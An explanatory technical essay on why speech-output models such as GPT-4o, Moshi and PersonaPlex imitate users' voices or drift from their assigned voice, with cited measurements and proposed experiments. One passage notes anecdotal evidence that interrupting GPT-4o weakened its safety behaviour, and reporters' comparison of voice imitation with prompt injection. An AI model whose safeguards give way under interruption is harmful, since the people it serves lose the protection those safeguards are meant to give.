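A clear ending lowers the odds. If a complete question followed by silence divides them by 100, the probability falls to about 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000. The same model would then be nearly 5,000 times as likely to continue in the user's voice after the unclear ending as after the clear one.

If 2 per cent of turns ended unclearly, about 99 per cent of these failures would follow those turns. OpenAI describes a pattern of this kind when it connects some instances to short and often inaudible messages. The explanation predicts this pattern, but other causes could also produce it, so the pattern doesn't confirm the explanation.

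Sampling at a lower temperature would make the wrong voice less likely but wouldn't eliminate it. AudioLM used a temperature of 0.8 in the stage that determines the voice. If one draw decided between two voices, that setting would raise the odds to the power 1/0.8. Odds of 0.05 for the wrong voice would fall to about 0.024, and its probability would fall from 4.8 per cent to 2.3 per cent.

### Why a wrong start tends to continue

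A single wrong token would usually be inaudible. Imitation becomes noticeable because the first sounds in the wrong voice join the context, and the model predicts the next sounds partly from them. Real speakers rarely change in the middle of an utterance, so a few sounds that resemble the user's voice are good evidence that the user is speaking.

To continue the illustration, suppose the odds of the user's voice start at 0.05 and each frame that sounds more like the user than like the assigned voice multiplies them by three. With frames of 80 milliseconds, as in Moshi, the probability rises quickly:

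| Frames resembling the user | Time | Probability that the user's voice continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 ms | 4.8% |
| 1 | 80 ms | 13% |
| 2 | 160 ms | 31% |
| 3 | 240 ms | 57% |
| 4 | 320 ms | 80% |
| 5 | 400 ms | 92% |

In less than half a second, an unlikely voice has become the expected one. Replies still usually stay in the assigned voice, because it starts out much more likely and frames that resemble it make it more likely still. The feedback strengthens whichever voice is more likely, so the failure sounds like a clean switch to another person rather than a blend of two voices.

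Training may also leave the model poorly prepared to recover after it starts speaking in the user's voice. Borsos and colleagues trained each stage of AudioLM in the standard way, to predict the next token from the true earlier tokens of a recording, so the context never contained the model's own mistakes. People in real recordings hardly ever start a sentence in someone else's voice and then return to their own, so the model has almost no examples of the correction it would need to make.

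The voice prompt remains in the context and still makes the assigned voice more likely, so the model can return to that voice. Recent audio can also influence the output slowly, which is one way a voice could change over a long conversation.

If this account is right, imitation should mostly begin at the start of a reply or after a pause. In the middle of a fluent sentence, the model has just produced dozens of frames in the assigned voice, which makes a switch very unlikely. The GPT-4o clip is slight evidence against this account, because the voice seems to change partway through an answer.

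### Missing a turn boundary, or predicting the user's next turn

In dialogue, the model could go wrong in two ways. It could miss the turn boundary, treat the user's utterance as unfinished, and continue it. Or it could give its own reply, fail to stop, and then generate what the user might say next.

| | Missed boundary | User's next turn |
|---|---|---|
| When the user's voice begins | At the start of the reply | After the model has given a reply, or part of one |
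| What the words do | Finish the user's sentence or thought | Respond to what the model said |
| What should make it more likely | A user turn that breaks off | A reply that runs past its natural end |

A text model without enough training as an assistant may answer a question and then write the user's next message too, which looks like a formatting error. A speech model that makes the same mistake also has to generate a voice for that message, and the most plausible voice is the user's.

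The one word from the GPT-4o clip in OpenAI's caption, "No!", is limited evidence, but it fits some explanations better than others.

People usually say "No!" in response to somebody else, so it is more likely to begin a new turn than to finish a half-spoken sentence. This supports the idea that the model was predicting the user's next turn, in which the user interrupts to disagree. Laptop Mag described the switch as happening mid-answer, which also counts against the simplest version of the missed-boundary explanation.

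On the other hand, listeners in *ChatGPT unexpectedly began speaking in a user’s cloned voice during testing* heard the "No!" in the usual male voice and only the words after it in the tester's. If they are right, the tester's supposed interruption did not begin in the tester's voice. OpenAI's phrase "continuing the sentence" also fits a change of voice within one sentence better than a change of turns.

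This suggests another possibility, that the model may keep track of the turns and give its own answer but take the voice from the wrong part of the context. GPT-4o learned to copy a voice sample, and the user's speech is also a voice sample. Some reporters' comparison with prompt injection amounts to this idea. A shout might make the error more likely, because a shouted word sounds less like the preset voice than calm speech does and so gives the model less evidence for continuing in that voice. This is speculation, but the clip doesn't rule it out.

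The unverified reports from users are easier to classify. In the Python case, the imitation came after the model's own answer. The imitated voice said "yeah" and something about getting started, which is roughly what a person might say after hearing an explanation. Frederik's account follows the same pattern. If these reports are accurate, the model was predicting the user's next turn, and a missed boundary would not explain the imitation.

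OpenAI's remark about short and inaudible messages may point to a missed boundary, but it doesn't settle the question. When a message is cut off halfway, a natural continuation is the rest of that message. But when a message is only a cough, the user hasn't yet replied to what the model asked or told them. The most natural thing to come next is that reply, so a model predicting how the conversation would continue could well produce the user speaking. Interruptions complicate matters further because they leave both a broken-off reply from the model and, often, a very short turn from the user. OpenAI mentions anecdotal evidence that interrupting GPT-4o while it was talking weakened its safety behaviour in general.

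On the available evidence, predicting the user's next turn explains the user reports better than a missed boundary does, and explains the clip slightly better. AudioLM's results show that a missed boundary could also cause the imitation, because that model finished cut-off utterances in the speaker's own voice. One system could fail in both ways.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

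Studying this failure by waiting for it to happen would be slow. If a model imitated the user once in 100,000 replies, researchers would need about 300,000 replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. With an open model, they can instead feed in a prepared recording and read off the probability that the model assigns to each token. They can then see what raises the probability of a continuation, even one that the model would almost never produce.

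For each test conversation, researchers would prepare three short scripts: the rest of the user's sentence, an answer to the user, and the user's response to that answer. They would record each script in both the user's voice and the model's assigned voice. They would then keep everything else the same and vary whether the user's turn ended with a complete sentence, a word cut in half, or a nearly inaudible mumble.

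If the model misses the boundary between turns, cutting the user off mid-sentence should make the rest of that sentence, in the user's voice, more probable at the start of the model's reply. If the model is predicting the user's next turn, that turn in the user's voice should already be fairly probable at the end of the reply, even when the user's earlier turn ended cleanly. If the model keeps track of the turns but picks the wrong voice, an answer to the user in the user's own voice should become more probable. Changes in probability across many speakers would be more informative than any single value, because some recordings are easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the voice.

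MiMo-Audio would be a reasonable model to start with, since Xiaomi has released its weights and built both a version without assistant training and a post-trained one. Running the same recordings through both would also test the argument's weakest premise, that later training only changes which voice the model prefers. If post-training cut the probability of the user's voice to almost zero, even after a broken-off turn, the premise would be false, at least for MiMo-Audio. If the probability fell but rose sharply again whenever the user was cut off, the premise would look sound. Applying either result to GPT-4o would still require assuming that the two models work alike, and only OpenAI has the access to check that.

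## Why an assigned voice drifts over a long conversation

Three mechanisms could cause speaker drift. They can all operate in the same model, but they would cause different patterns of drift, varying in which voices drift, when, and towards what.

### Three possible causes

The first possible cause is that the voice prompt loses its influence. For a zero-shot voice, the prompt is the model's only example of that voice, and it comes at the start of the context. Most speech-output models are transformers, networks that compute each new output from a weighted mix of earlier tokens. The weights, called attention, add up to 1, so a longer conversation leaves less for each token on average. If a model spread its attention evenly, a ten-second prompt would receive 14 per cent after one minute of conversation (10/70), 4 per cent after four minutes and 1.6 per cent after ten. Real networks don't spread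 attention evenly, and training can make them keep a high weight on the prompt.

Some models, however, keep only the last few minutes of context, so they eventually lose the voice prompt altogether. If this mechanism is right, the voice should become much less stable once the prompt is gone. A model whose voice comes from training alone should show no such change.

The second possible cause is that errors accumulate through the model's own earlier speech. If the first reply is slightly too deep, the second has both the prompt and a slightly-too-deep example to follow. Write eₜ for the distance between the assigned voice and the voice of reply t. A very simple model of the process is:

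eₜ₊₁ = r × eₜ + b

Suppose each reply adds a new error b and carries over a share r of the old error. If b is 0.02 and r is 1, the error grows by 0.02 with every reply and reaches 0.2 after ten. If r is 0.5, the error goes 0.02, 0.03, 0.035 and never exceeds 0.04. Errors therefore accumulate without limit only if nothing pulls the voice back toward the assigned one. The voice prompt could do this, so losing it might also start the accumulation.

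The third possible cause is a pull towards voices that were common in the training data. A few seconds of speech leave out much about a voice, such as how it sounds when asking a question or laughing. The network has to fill these gaps from what it learned in training, so an unusual voice may become a little more ordinary with each reply. If this is the cause, voices from the training data should hardly drift, while unfamiliar voices should drift towards common training voices. Accumulated errors alone could instead take the voice in a different direction in each conversation.

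### NVIDIA's test of familiar and unfamiliar voices

NVIDIA's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (September 2026) describes an open full-duplex system and includes a test comparing the two kinds of voice. NVIDIA tested only the speech decoder, which turns the system's text into sound. The decoder takes its voice from a three-second voice prompt and runs continuously through the conversation, producing silence while the user speaks.

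The decoder receives no audio from the user, so it could not have copied a user's voice in this test, and the results concern only drift.

Casanova, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceChat-TTS*, give the full design. They built artificial conversations by grouping sentences read by the same person in LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook recordings. The unfamiliar voices came from the collection's "test-clean" portion, and the familiar ones were five speakers from the decoder's training data. The researchers ran each experiment ten times because the decoder samples its output at random. They then measured speaker similarity to the voice prompt with an embedding network called TitaNet-Large:

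| Turns | Unfamiliar voices | Change | Familiar voices | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.757 | | 0.785 | |
| 2 | 0.710 | −0.047 | 0.789 | +0.004 |
| 3 | 0.696 | −0.014 | 0.778 | −0.011 |
| 4 | 0.685 | −0.011 | 0.778 | 0.000 |

Scores fell by 0.072 for the unfamiliar voices but only 0.007 for the familiar ones. Real recordings of the unfamiliar speakers scored 0.830 against the same prompts, so the gap between the decoder and a real recording about doubled for these speakers, from 0.073 to 0.145.

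The two other measures of the speech barely changed. For unfamiliar voices, a speech recogniser got 2.0 per cent of the words wrong with one turn and 2.2 per cent with four, a difference within the margin of error. An automatic estimate of sound quality went from 4.380 to 4.376. A developer who monitored only these measures would have missed the drift.

NVIDIA concludes that the drift comes mainly from using zero-shot voices, not from running the decoder continuously. The comparison supports this. With both kinds of voice, the prompt moved further back in the context with each turn while the decoder's own output accumulated. If either process were enough to cause the drift, the familiar voices should have drifted too. Familiarity therefore matters, which favours the third mechanism.

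But the test doesn't show that familiar voices pulled the output toward them, because two other explanations predict the same table. The decoder may need the prompt only for voices it hasn't already learned, so a receding prompt would affect only those voices. Or it may correct small errors in a familiar voice because it has learned what that voice should sound like, which means a lower r in the simple model above.

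To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the drifting voices came to sound like. NVIDIA measured only their similarity to the prompt. Evidence that the voices had also become more similar to particular training voices by the fourth turn would make the case for a pull much stronger.

*Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind from another model. It describes adding new voices to the speech generator of Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba. In chat answers, a new English voice changed into one that had a similarity of 0.97 to a Chinese speaker added in the same training. The embedding network could barely tell that speaker apart from Chelsie, the existing voice used as the starting point for the new ones. It is therefore uncertain which of the two the English voice changed into, but the model had learned both.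 The change also differed between chatting and reading aloud, so it isn't a clear example of gradual drift.

Casanova and colleagues suggest that alternating between speech and silence also contributes to drift. While the user talks, the decoder's recent context fills with silence, which carries no information about the voice. They did not test this effect separately, and they acknowledge that they have no controlled experiments on the decoder's individual components.

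The comparison is also limited because it included only five familiar speakers, who may have had unusually consistent or well-recorded voices. The test would have been more convincing if NVIDIA had trained two copies of the decoder, each on a different half of the speakers, and tested both copies on all of them. Each voice could then be compared between a copy that was trained on it and one that wasn't.

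### Why four turns don't predict ten

It is tempting to extend NVIDIA's figures to longer conversations. On a straight line, the unfamiliar voices lose 0.024 per turn:

(0.757 − 0.685) / 3 = 0.024

0.757 − 9 × 0.024 = 0.541

That would put similarity at about 0.54 by turn 10, a severe loss. But the decline wasn't linear, and almost two-thirds of it came between turns 1 and 2. If similarity fell by 0.011 on every later turn, as it did on the last one measured, it would be 0.62 at turn 10. If each loss were instead 11/14 of the previous one, continuing the latest trend, similarity would be 0.65 at turn 10 and would never fall much below that.

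Even these estimates are uncertain, because they depend on a difference of 0.011 between two figures with margins of error of 0.001 and 0.005. The true loss at that step could easily be 50% smaller or larger.

It is also unclear whether the figures describe single turns or averages. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* presents 0.685 as the score of the fourth turn, but Casanova and colleagues label the same figure by the number of consecutive turns generated. If it is an average over all four turns, the individual scores would be roughly 0.757, 0.663, 0.668 and 0.652. The score would then have dropped once, after the first turn, and stayed almost level, which looks more like a problem with resuming after the first silence than steady drift.

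The curve could also bend downwards later. NVIDIA trained the system on audio clips of at most about two minutes, and the system may behave quite differently beyond that length.

### Google's earlier measurement over thirty seconds

In *SoundStorm*, Borsos, Sharifi and colleagues at Google (2023) measured a related problem over much shorter stretches of speech. The paper introduced a faster way to generate AudioLM's acoustic tokens, which fills in the tokens for a whole clip in parallel, over several rounds, instead of producing them one after another.

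To test for drift, the researchers trained a network to recognise whether two short clips came from the same recording. They gave each system a three-second prompt and used the network to compare it with later stretches of the output. For clips of 4 to 10 seconds, AudioLM and SoundStorm both scored 0.96, and the original recordings scored 0.97. For clips of 20 to 30 seconds, AudioLM scored 0.86, SoundStorm 0.91 and the originals 0.93. Because scores fell even for real recordings, only the gap to the originals counts as drift. That gap grew from 0.01 to 0.07 for AudioLM and from 0.01 to 0.02 for SoundStorm.

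AudioLM's procedure made drift likely. Generating 30 seconds in one pass took too much computation, so the researchers generated ten-second chunks and used the last three seconds of each as the prompt for the next. After the first chunk, AudioLM no longer had the original prompt and was imitating the voice in its own output. The lost prompt and accumulating errors explain the result equally well, because the procedure combined them.

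It's not clear that the speaker's identity drifted. The network responded to recording conditions as well as voices, and the researchers' separate measure of speaker similarity did not fall as clips got longer. AudioLM scored 0.46 on short clips and 0.48 on long ones. A change in the apparent room or microphone could explain much of the drift.

### Ten-minute conversations with open models

Much longer measurements now exist. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, ran 90 simulated ten-minute conversations with each of four open models. A language model wrote the user's lines in response to what the speech model had said, and a synthesiser read them aloud. The researchers used the model's own first minute as the reference and compared later speech with it in chunks of two to three seconds:

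| Minute | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Moshi | PersonaPlex | Raon-SpeechChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.775 | 0.682 | 0.733 | 0.816 |
| 3–4 | 0.771 | 0.654 | 0.698 | 0.806 |
| 5–6 | 0.762 | 0.630 | 0.556 | 0.794 |
| 7–8 | 0.764 | 0.590 | 0.327 | 0.688 |
| 9–10 | 0.734 | too few | 0.284 | 0.234 |

Linear extrapolation from PersonaPlex's early drift greatly underestimates its later drift. Its voice similarity fell by 0.035 between the second minute and the fourth. At that rate, it would have been about 0.59 in the tenth minute, but it was 0.28.

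The timing of PersonaPlex's decline is the best evidence for the first mechanism. The model keeps only 240 seconds of context, so its voice prompt should drop out after about four minutes. Similarity fell by about 0.018 a minute up to that point and by 0.093 a minute over the next four minutes, about five times as fast.

Moshi is a useful comparison because PersonaPlex is built on it and has the same 240-second limit. Moshi had no voice prompt to lose in these tests, and its voice declined by about 0.015 a minute both before and after that limit.

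This is still not proof, because the voice may have deteriorated as part of a general breakdown. PersonaPlex also loses its written instructions when the start of the context drops out, and its conversation quality fell from 4.2 to 2.1 on a five-point scale over the same period. However, the words were still mostly clear in the eighth minute, when a speech recogniser's transcript differed from the model's intended text by 24 per cent. The loss of the voice was therefore well advanced before the speech became unintelligible.

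Raon-SpeechChat probably failed in a different way. It keeps its whole context and had no voice prompt in the test, so losing a prompt can't explain its collapse. Its voice was fairly stable for seven minutes, then deteriorated along with its speech. In the last minute, transcripts of its speech had an error rate of 98.7 per cent when compared with the intended words. In one conversation, the intended text was "Let me know when Alright", but the recogniser transcribed the audio as "Shyash sh". A low similarity score for sounds like that is weak evidence that the model has adopted another person's voice.

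MiniCPM-o 4.5 had a voice prompt, kept its whole context and held its voice well, so drift over ten minutes isn't inevitable. Its main problem was that it failed to answer more and more often.

Moshi's voice comes from its training, yet it slowly drifted from where it started, which complicates NVIDIA's finding about familiar voices. Accumulating errors could explain the drift, and NVIDIA's four turns may have been too few for it to appear in familiar voices.

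The later figures come from fewer conversations, because the simulation ended a conversation after three unanswered turns in a row. Raon-SpeechChat's last figure comes from 12 conversations and PersonaPlex's from 49. Kim and colleagues also report only how far each voice moved from how it sounded at the start, so some of the drift could be movement towards the user's voice. They could easily have checked this, because all their simulated users spoke in one synthetic voice.

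To reduce drift in PersonaPlex, Kim and colleagues trained one version of the model to behave in long conversations as it did in short ones. A second version had the same kind of training and also kept the prompt permanently, along with about ten seconds of recent conversation and a compressed record of the rest. In minutes 8 to 10, similarity was 0.34 for the original model, 0.53 for the first version and 0.62 for the second. Training alone produced more than two-thirds of the second version's improvement, so a missing prompt is unlikely to explain all of the drift.

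In 20-minute conversations, twice as long as those in training, the first version fell to 0.16 and the second held at 0.58. Keeping the prompt may have caused the difference. But the second version also had much less of its own earlier speech in full detail, which should slow the accumulation of errors, so the result doesn't show how much each mechanism contributed.

### Losing a style without losing the voice

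Kim and colleagues used a commercial model, GPT-Live-1, in one experiment, but only to play the user. The closest measurements for commercial models concern speaking style rather than speaker identity. A speaker told to sound sad may stop doing so after a few lines but still have recognisably the same voice.

Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025), in *Style Amnesia*, asked five models to keep a given emotion, accent, volume or speed throughout a conversation. They tested ten styles on 100 topics, for 1,000 conversations per model, with four replies in each. Automatic judges decided whether each reply had the requested style. If Fⱼ is the percentage of conversations in which reply j had it, the degradation rate is the average loss over the later replies:

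D = [max(F₁ − F₂, 0) + max(F₁ − F₃, 0) + max(F₁ − F₄, 0)] / 3

A model that sounded sad in 90 per cent of first replies and then in 60, 50 and 40 per cent would have a rate of (30 + 40 + 50) / 3 = 40 points. The results varied enormously between models and between styles:

| Degradation in points | Sad | Indian accent | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live | 21.3 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 26.7 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 8.1 |
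| GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 49.7 | 4.0 | 20.9 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 14.0 | 5.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |

The fifth model, Qwen2.5-Omni, lost about 14 points on sadness. A low rate can also mean that a model never managed the style in the first place. Step-Audio 2 mini produced an Indian accent in only 32 per cent of its first replies, so that figure could not fall far in later replies.

The accent figures are more reliable than the emotion figures. The researchers measured how well each judge agreed with human listeners, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The accent judge scored 0.81 and the emotion judge scored 0.48. GPT-4o mini's loss of the Indian accent is therefore better established than its loss of sadness, even though the measured loss of sadness was larger.

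None of these figures measures speaker drift. A voice can become more cheerful without sounding like a different person, and the researchers did not compare speaker embeddings. The words also became less sad, so the change was not only in the sound of the voice.

The causes may still overlap. In Step-Audio 2 mini, the share of attention on the instruction to speak slowly fell from 8.6 per cent in the first reply to 0.6 per cent in the fourth. The first mechanism would dilute attention to a voice prompt in a similar way, although this instruction was about speed. The models also did best with happy or neutral speech and a North American accent, which were mostly their defaults, so unusual styles tend to fade, which resembles the third mechanism.

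The commercial models drifted from the instructed style without forgetting the instruction. When Lin and colleagues asked them to restate it before a reply, they did so correctly at least 93 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini named the sad style every time but mostly failed to produce it. Restating the instruction reduced its loss of sadness from 65.3 points to 30.3. A voice prompt might likewise remain in a model's context and still have too little effect on how the model sounds.

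## Training and designing a model to keep one voice

Developers have published four main ways of keeping a speech-output model to one voice. In all but the one used in NVIDIA's VoiceChat, the network that generates the reply's sound also receives the user's audio, so the user's voice can still affect how the reply sounds.

| | What sets the voice | Does the user's audio reach the part that makes the sound? |
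|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Post-training on replies that match a voice sample in the system message | Yes |
| Moshi | Training on one actor's voice, with separate streams for user and model | Yes |
| PersonaPlex | A voice prompt on the model's own channel | Yes |
| VoiceChat | A voice prompt given to a separate decoder | No |

### GPT-4o: training on replies in the right voice

OpenAI post-trained GPT-4o on example conversations with an "ideal completion", which is the reply the model should learn to produce. In all of the audio examples, the ideal completion used the voice sample in the system message as its base voice. If v is that sample, u is the user's speech and y is the ideal reply, training reduces

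loss = −log p(y | v, u)

The loss is small only when the model assigns a high probability to the tokens of y, which sound like v. The same words in the user's voice would have different acoustic tokens, so a model that assigned a high probability to those tokens instead would have a higher loss.

To follow the voice sample, the model uses the same copying ability that lets it imitate a user. It first has to pick out the right stretch of audio in its context, and picking the user's audio by mistake is enough to cause imitation. Post-training makes this mistake less likely.

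Instead of learning to copy the voice in the sample, GPT-4o could have memorised the few preset voices and used the sample only to identify which one to use. Training on replies in preset voices would reward this as much as real copying. But the model could probably already copy voices after its first phase of training, and memorising the presets wouldn't remove that ability.

OpenAI also used a diverse set of input voices in post-training, so that GPT-4o would behave the same way whoever was speaking. This should help the model choose the right audio, because it learns that the same preset voice can follow many different user voices. To test this, the company set the assistant's voice to a preset called Shimmer and played questions in 27 other English voices from many countries. It scored the accuracy and safety of the answers, but not whether the replies still sounded like Shimmer.

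OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of voice errors before and after post-training, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the training helped. OpenAI evidently didn't think it was enough, since it added a separate program to check the output.

### Why the two speakers need different voices in training

If a developer synthesised both sides of every training conversation in the same voice, a model could produce the right voice by copying either the voice prompt or the user. Both rules would give the same loss, so training would not favour copying the prompt.

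If the user and the model share a voice in only 10 per cent of training conversations, copying the user's voice gives the right result 10 per cent of the time, while copying the voice in the prompt always does, so training strongly favours the prompt. If the two voices differ in every conversation, copying the user never gives the right result.

The user's and assistant's voices in training conversations should also be chosen independently at random. If a developer always paired deep-voiced users with a high-voiced assistant, the model could learn to infer its own voice from the user's. An unusual user voice might then lead it to speak in an unusual voice, even if it never imitates the user.

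Several projects vary the speakers' voices in their training conversations. *Chronological Thinking in Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Language Models* (2025) describes drawing two distinct speakers at random from a library for each conversation and cloning their voices to synthesise it. For PersonaPlex's question-and-answer conversations, Roy and colleagues chose a random voice sample for each role. Moshi's developers varied only the user's voice, because Moshi always had the same voice.

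Neither the developers of Moshi nor those of PersonaPlex trained a second model on shared voices for comparison. The case for distinct voices therefore rests on reasoning about the training loss, though that reasoning is simple and hard to fault.

### Moshi: one voice and separate streams

Moshi learned to speak in a single voice only at the end of its training. Défossez and colleagues trained it on audio in four stages:

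1. The model learned from 7 million hours of recordings, with all the speakers mixed into one stream.
2. The researchers split the same recordings into two streams, one for a randomly chosen speaker and one for everybody else.
3. They used 2,000 hours of telephone calls in which each side had its own recording, and again chose the main speaker at random.
4. They used more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversations. Moshi's side was always in the voice of one actor, who had recorded monologues in over 70 speaking styles, and the user's side was in a random voice.

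During the first three stages, the model was learning to speak in any voice. The last stage taught it to use the actor's voice regardless of how the user sounded. Unlike GPT-4o's post-training, this stage didn't require the model to copy a voice from its context, because the correct voice was always the same.

Moshi's audio and the user's are separate streams, but the large network receives them combined, so the user's voice isn't isolated. At each 80-millisecond step, the network receives 17 tokens: one for text, eight for Moshi's audio and eight for the user's. It looks up a vector for each token and adds the vectors together. Each stream has its own lookup tables, so the network can still learn which sounds came from whom.

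The user's voice also remains recognisable deep inside the network. In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026), Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues played recordings of people reading aloud to Moshi and trained a separate program to recognise the speakers from the network's internal states. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the program is set to accept the wrong person as often as it rejects the right one. The rate was 7.3 per cent on the first of the large network's 32 layers, 5.6 per cent on a middle one and 6.4 per cent on the last, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

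The last layer's output goes to the small network that picks Moshi's audio tokens, so that network has information about the user's voice when it generates the reply. The experiment doesn't show that this information affects how Moshi sounds, and Moshi may have learned not to use it.

Separate streams should still reduce the kind of imitation in which a model generates the user's next turn, though Défossez and colleagues did not test this effect on its own. In training, Moshi learns to predict the user's audio as well as its own. During use, the software discards the prediction for the user's stream and substitutes the real sound from the microphone. If the model predicts that the user will speak next, it can put that speech in the user's stream, where it is discarded instead of played. A model with only one stream might play it aloud in the user's voice.

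### Moshi's voice-consistency test

Moshi's developers did test directly for imitation, which makes their paper unusual. Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversations between Moshi and a synthetic second speaker. They used WavLM to compute a speaker embedding for each segment of Moshi's speech, then compared it with the first segment from Moshi and the first segment from the other speaker. A segment passed if

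similarity(segment, Moshi's first segment) > similarity(segment, other speaker's first segment)

The test excluded segments that began in the first 15 seconds, so that Moshi's opening turn would not be compared with itself. In the remaining segments, Moshi's voice was closer to its own reference 10,249 times (98.7 per cent) and to the other speaker's 133 times (1.3 per cent).

The researchers concluded that using one consistent voice in the final stage of training is enough to make Moshi robust. The result is good evidence that Moshi usually keeps its voice, but it doesn't show why. Finding out would require comparing Moshi with a version trained on many voices, or with one that had only a single stream.

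The 1.3 per cent isn't a reliable measure of how often Moshi imitates users. If all 133 segments, one in 78, were clear switches to the user's voice, people would hear them often. Some of the segments may have been too short for a reliable embedding, or the other speaker may have sounded like Moshi. The researchers don't report listening to these segments, or how often the same test would misjudge real recordings of two people.

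The test could also miss some failures. A segment with a similarity of 0.50 to Moshi's reference and 0.45 to the other speaker's would pass, even if Moshi's voice had moved much closer to the other speaker's. A synthetic speaker is also unlikely to reproduce the range of coughs, mumbles and car noise in real calls, which matters because OpenAI linked some of GPT-4o's imitation to short, inaudible messages.

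Défossez and colleagues also checked for drift by grouping segments by start time. The share of segments closer to Moshi's reference was 98.4 per cent at 20 to 25 seconds and between 99.1 and 99.3 per cent in each later group, up to 45 seconds. They took this to show no drift. That period is too short to rule out drift, since Kim and colleagues found a slow decline in Moshi's voice over several minutes.

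The time groups include 10,051 segments and, judging from their percentages, about 97 failures. If they come from the same set of 10,382 segments as the overall figures, the other 331 segments contain about 36 failures, a rate of roughly 11 per cent. Those segments must have begun either between 15 and 20 seconds or after 45 seconds. If most of them began after 45 seconds, Moshi's voice was less stable than the time groups suggest.

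### PersonaPlex: a voice prompt on the model's own channel

Moshi's approach doesn't work for a company that wants a different voice for each product. PersonaPlex, which NVIDIA built from Moshi's trained network, takes its voice from a prompt on the model's own audio channel.

Roy and colleagues say only that the 440 Hz tone on the user's channel during the prompt makes the conditioning stable, and they report no comparison with silence. The tone may help because it contains no voice, so the model receives only one voice during the prompt. It is also very unlike normal conversation, which may make the prompt easier to distinguish from the dialogue that follows.

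The developers also excluded the prompt from the training loss. If the prompt takes up the first P steps of a conversation with T steps, the loss is

L = ℓ(P+1) + ℓ(P+2) + … + ℓ(T)

where ℓ(t) is the loss at step t. The model gets no credit for predicting the recording in the prompt. It can lower its loss only by using the prompt to predict what comes later, including the voice of its own replies. If the loss covered the prompt too, training would also teach the model to generate the opening recordings themselves, in thousands of voices, which it never has to do in use.

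Roy and colleagues collected 26,296 voice samples and kept 2,630 of them for testing, so the test voices were zero-shot. They also varied the amount of training data:

| Share of the training data | Speaker similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|
| None (Moshi) | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.57 |

Moshi had already learned from 7 million hours of audio, and a quarter of the full dataset of about 2,250 hours, or about 560 hours, was enough for nearly all of the improvement. The most likely explanation is that Moshi had kept much of its ability to speak in other voices, even after its developers trained it to use only one. This supports the idea that later training mostly changes which voice a model prefers, but it isn't conclusive, because 560 hours might also be enough to relearn the skill.

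The released version of NVIDIA's PersonaPlex scored 0.65. Its developers had switched to a single speech synthesiser, Chatterbox, for all the synthetic conversations, and they attribute the improvement to its more consistent voices. This is plausible, because a model trained on conversations in which the assistant's voice drifts will learn to produce the same drift. But they also added 1,217 hours of real telephone conversations and replaced the real voice samples with synthetic ones, and they didn't test the three changes separately.

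The rival systems have fixed voices, so they could not use the prompts in this test. Gemini scored 0.00, Freeze-Omni 0.05, Qwen2.5-Omni 0.07 and Moshi 0.10. A system could hold its voice perfectly and still score 0.00. Moshi scored low even though 98.7 per cent of its segments were closer to its own reference in the other test.

To find out which model keeps its voice best, researchers have to compare each model's later speech with its own earlier speech. When Kim and colleagues did this over ten-minute conversations, PersonaPlex's voice changed much more than Moshi's.

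The similarity scores also don't measure whether PersonaPlex imitates its users, because Roy and colleagues compared its speech only with the prompt. The user's audio still enters the same network, as in Moshi. PersonaPlex may be more prone to imitation than Moshi, since its training rewards copying a voice from the context and the last stage of Moshi's training does not. But PersonaPlex is always trained to copy the voice in its own channel, which is a clearer signal of which voice to copy than GPT-4o would get if its voice sample and the user's speech shared one stream. Researchers could test for imitation by running the Moshi test on PersonaPlex unchanged, since its weights are public.

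### VoiceChat: a decoder that never receives the user's audio

NVIDIA's VoiceChat splits the work between two networks. The first takes in the user's speech and writes a reply as text. The second, a decoder, reads the reply aloud in the voice from a three-second audio prompt. This resembles older systems that chained separate programs together, but VoiceChat's language model works directly from the user's speech rather than from a transcript.

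Only text tokens and a few control symbols pass from the first network to the decoder. One symbol marks the start of a turn, another stops the decoder after an interruption, and padding fills the time when the assistant should be silent. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* describes how NVIDIA trained the two networks independently, so the first had no opportunity to learn to pass information about the user's voice to the decoder through its choice of words.

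Like the text-only link in the old chain, this rules out the kind of imitation that OpenAI reported, whatever noise comes through the microphone.

A separate decoder doesn't give this protection by itself. Casanova and colleagues note that some other systems connect the decoder to the main network through internal vectors. Those vectors may still carry the user's voice. When Kuzmin and colleagues tested a version of another full-duplex model, SALM-Duplex, they could partly recognise speakers from its last layer. The equal error rate was 20.1 per cent when the model took in speech through codec-like tokens, and 32.1 per cent when it used an encoder derived from speech recognition. Both are well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A decoder that received that layer's output could therefore get some information about the user's identity, although it would get less with the speech-recognition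 encoder.

VoiceChat can still fail in other ways. Its decoder drifts when it uses unfamiliar voices, as described in the previous section. The first network could also mistakenly write the user's next line. The decoder would then read that line in the assistant's voice, which would be confusing but wouldn't sound like the user.

This protection also prevents the decoder from adapting its rhythm and intonation to the user, because it doesn't receive the user's audio. Casanova and colleagues list this as a limitation. For example, if someone whispers a question because a baby is asleep, the first network might detect the whisper and keep its answer short, but it can't make the decoder whisper back.

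Some of this could be recovered without sending any audio. The interruption symbol already signals that the user has started talking. In a test with 200 interruptions, the decoder stopped speaking within 320 milliseconds 96.8 per cent of the time, and every time when the software also forced it to output silence. A developer could presumably add symbols for "whisper" or "speak gently" in the same way. A short list of symbols would convey much less than the user's actual voice, which is a limitation but would also make it safe.

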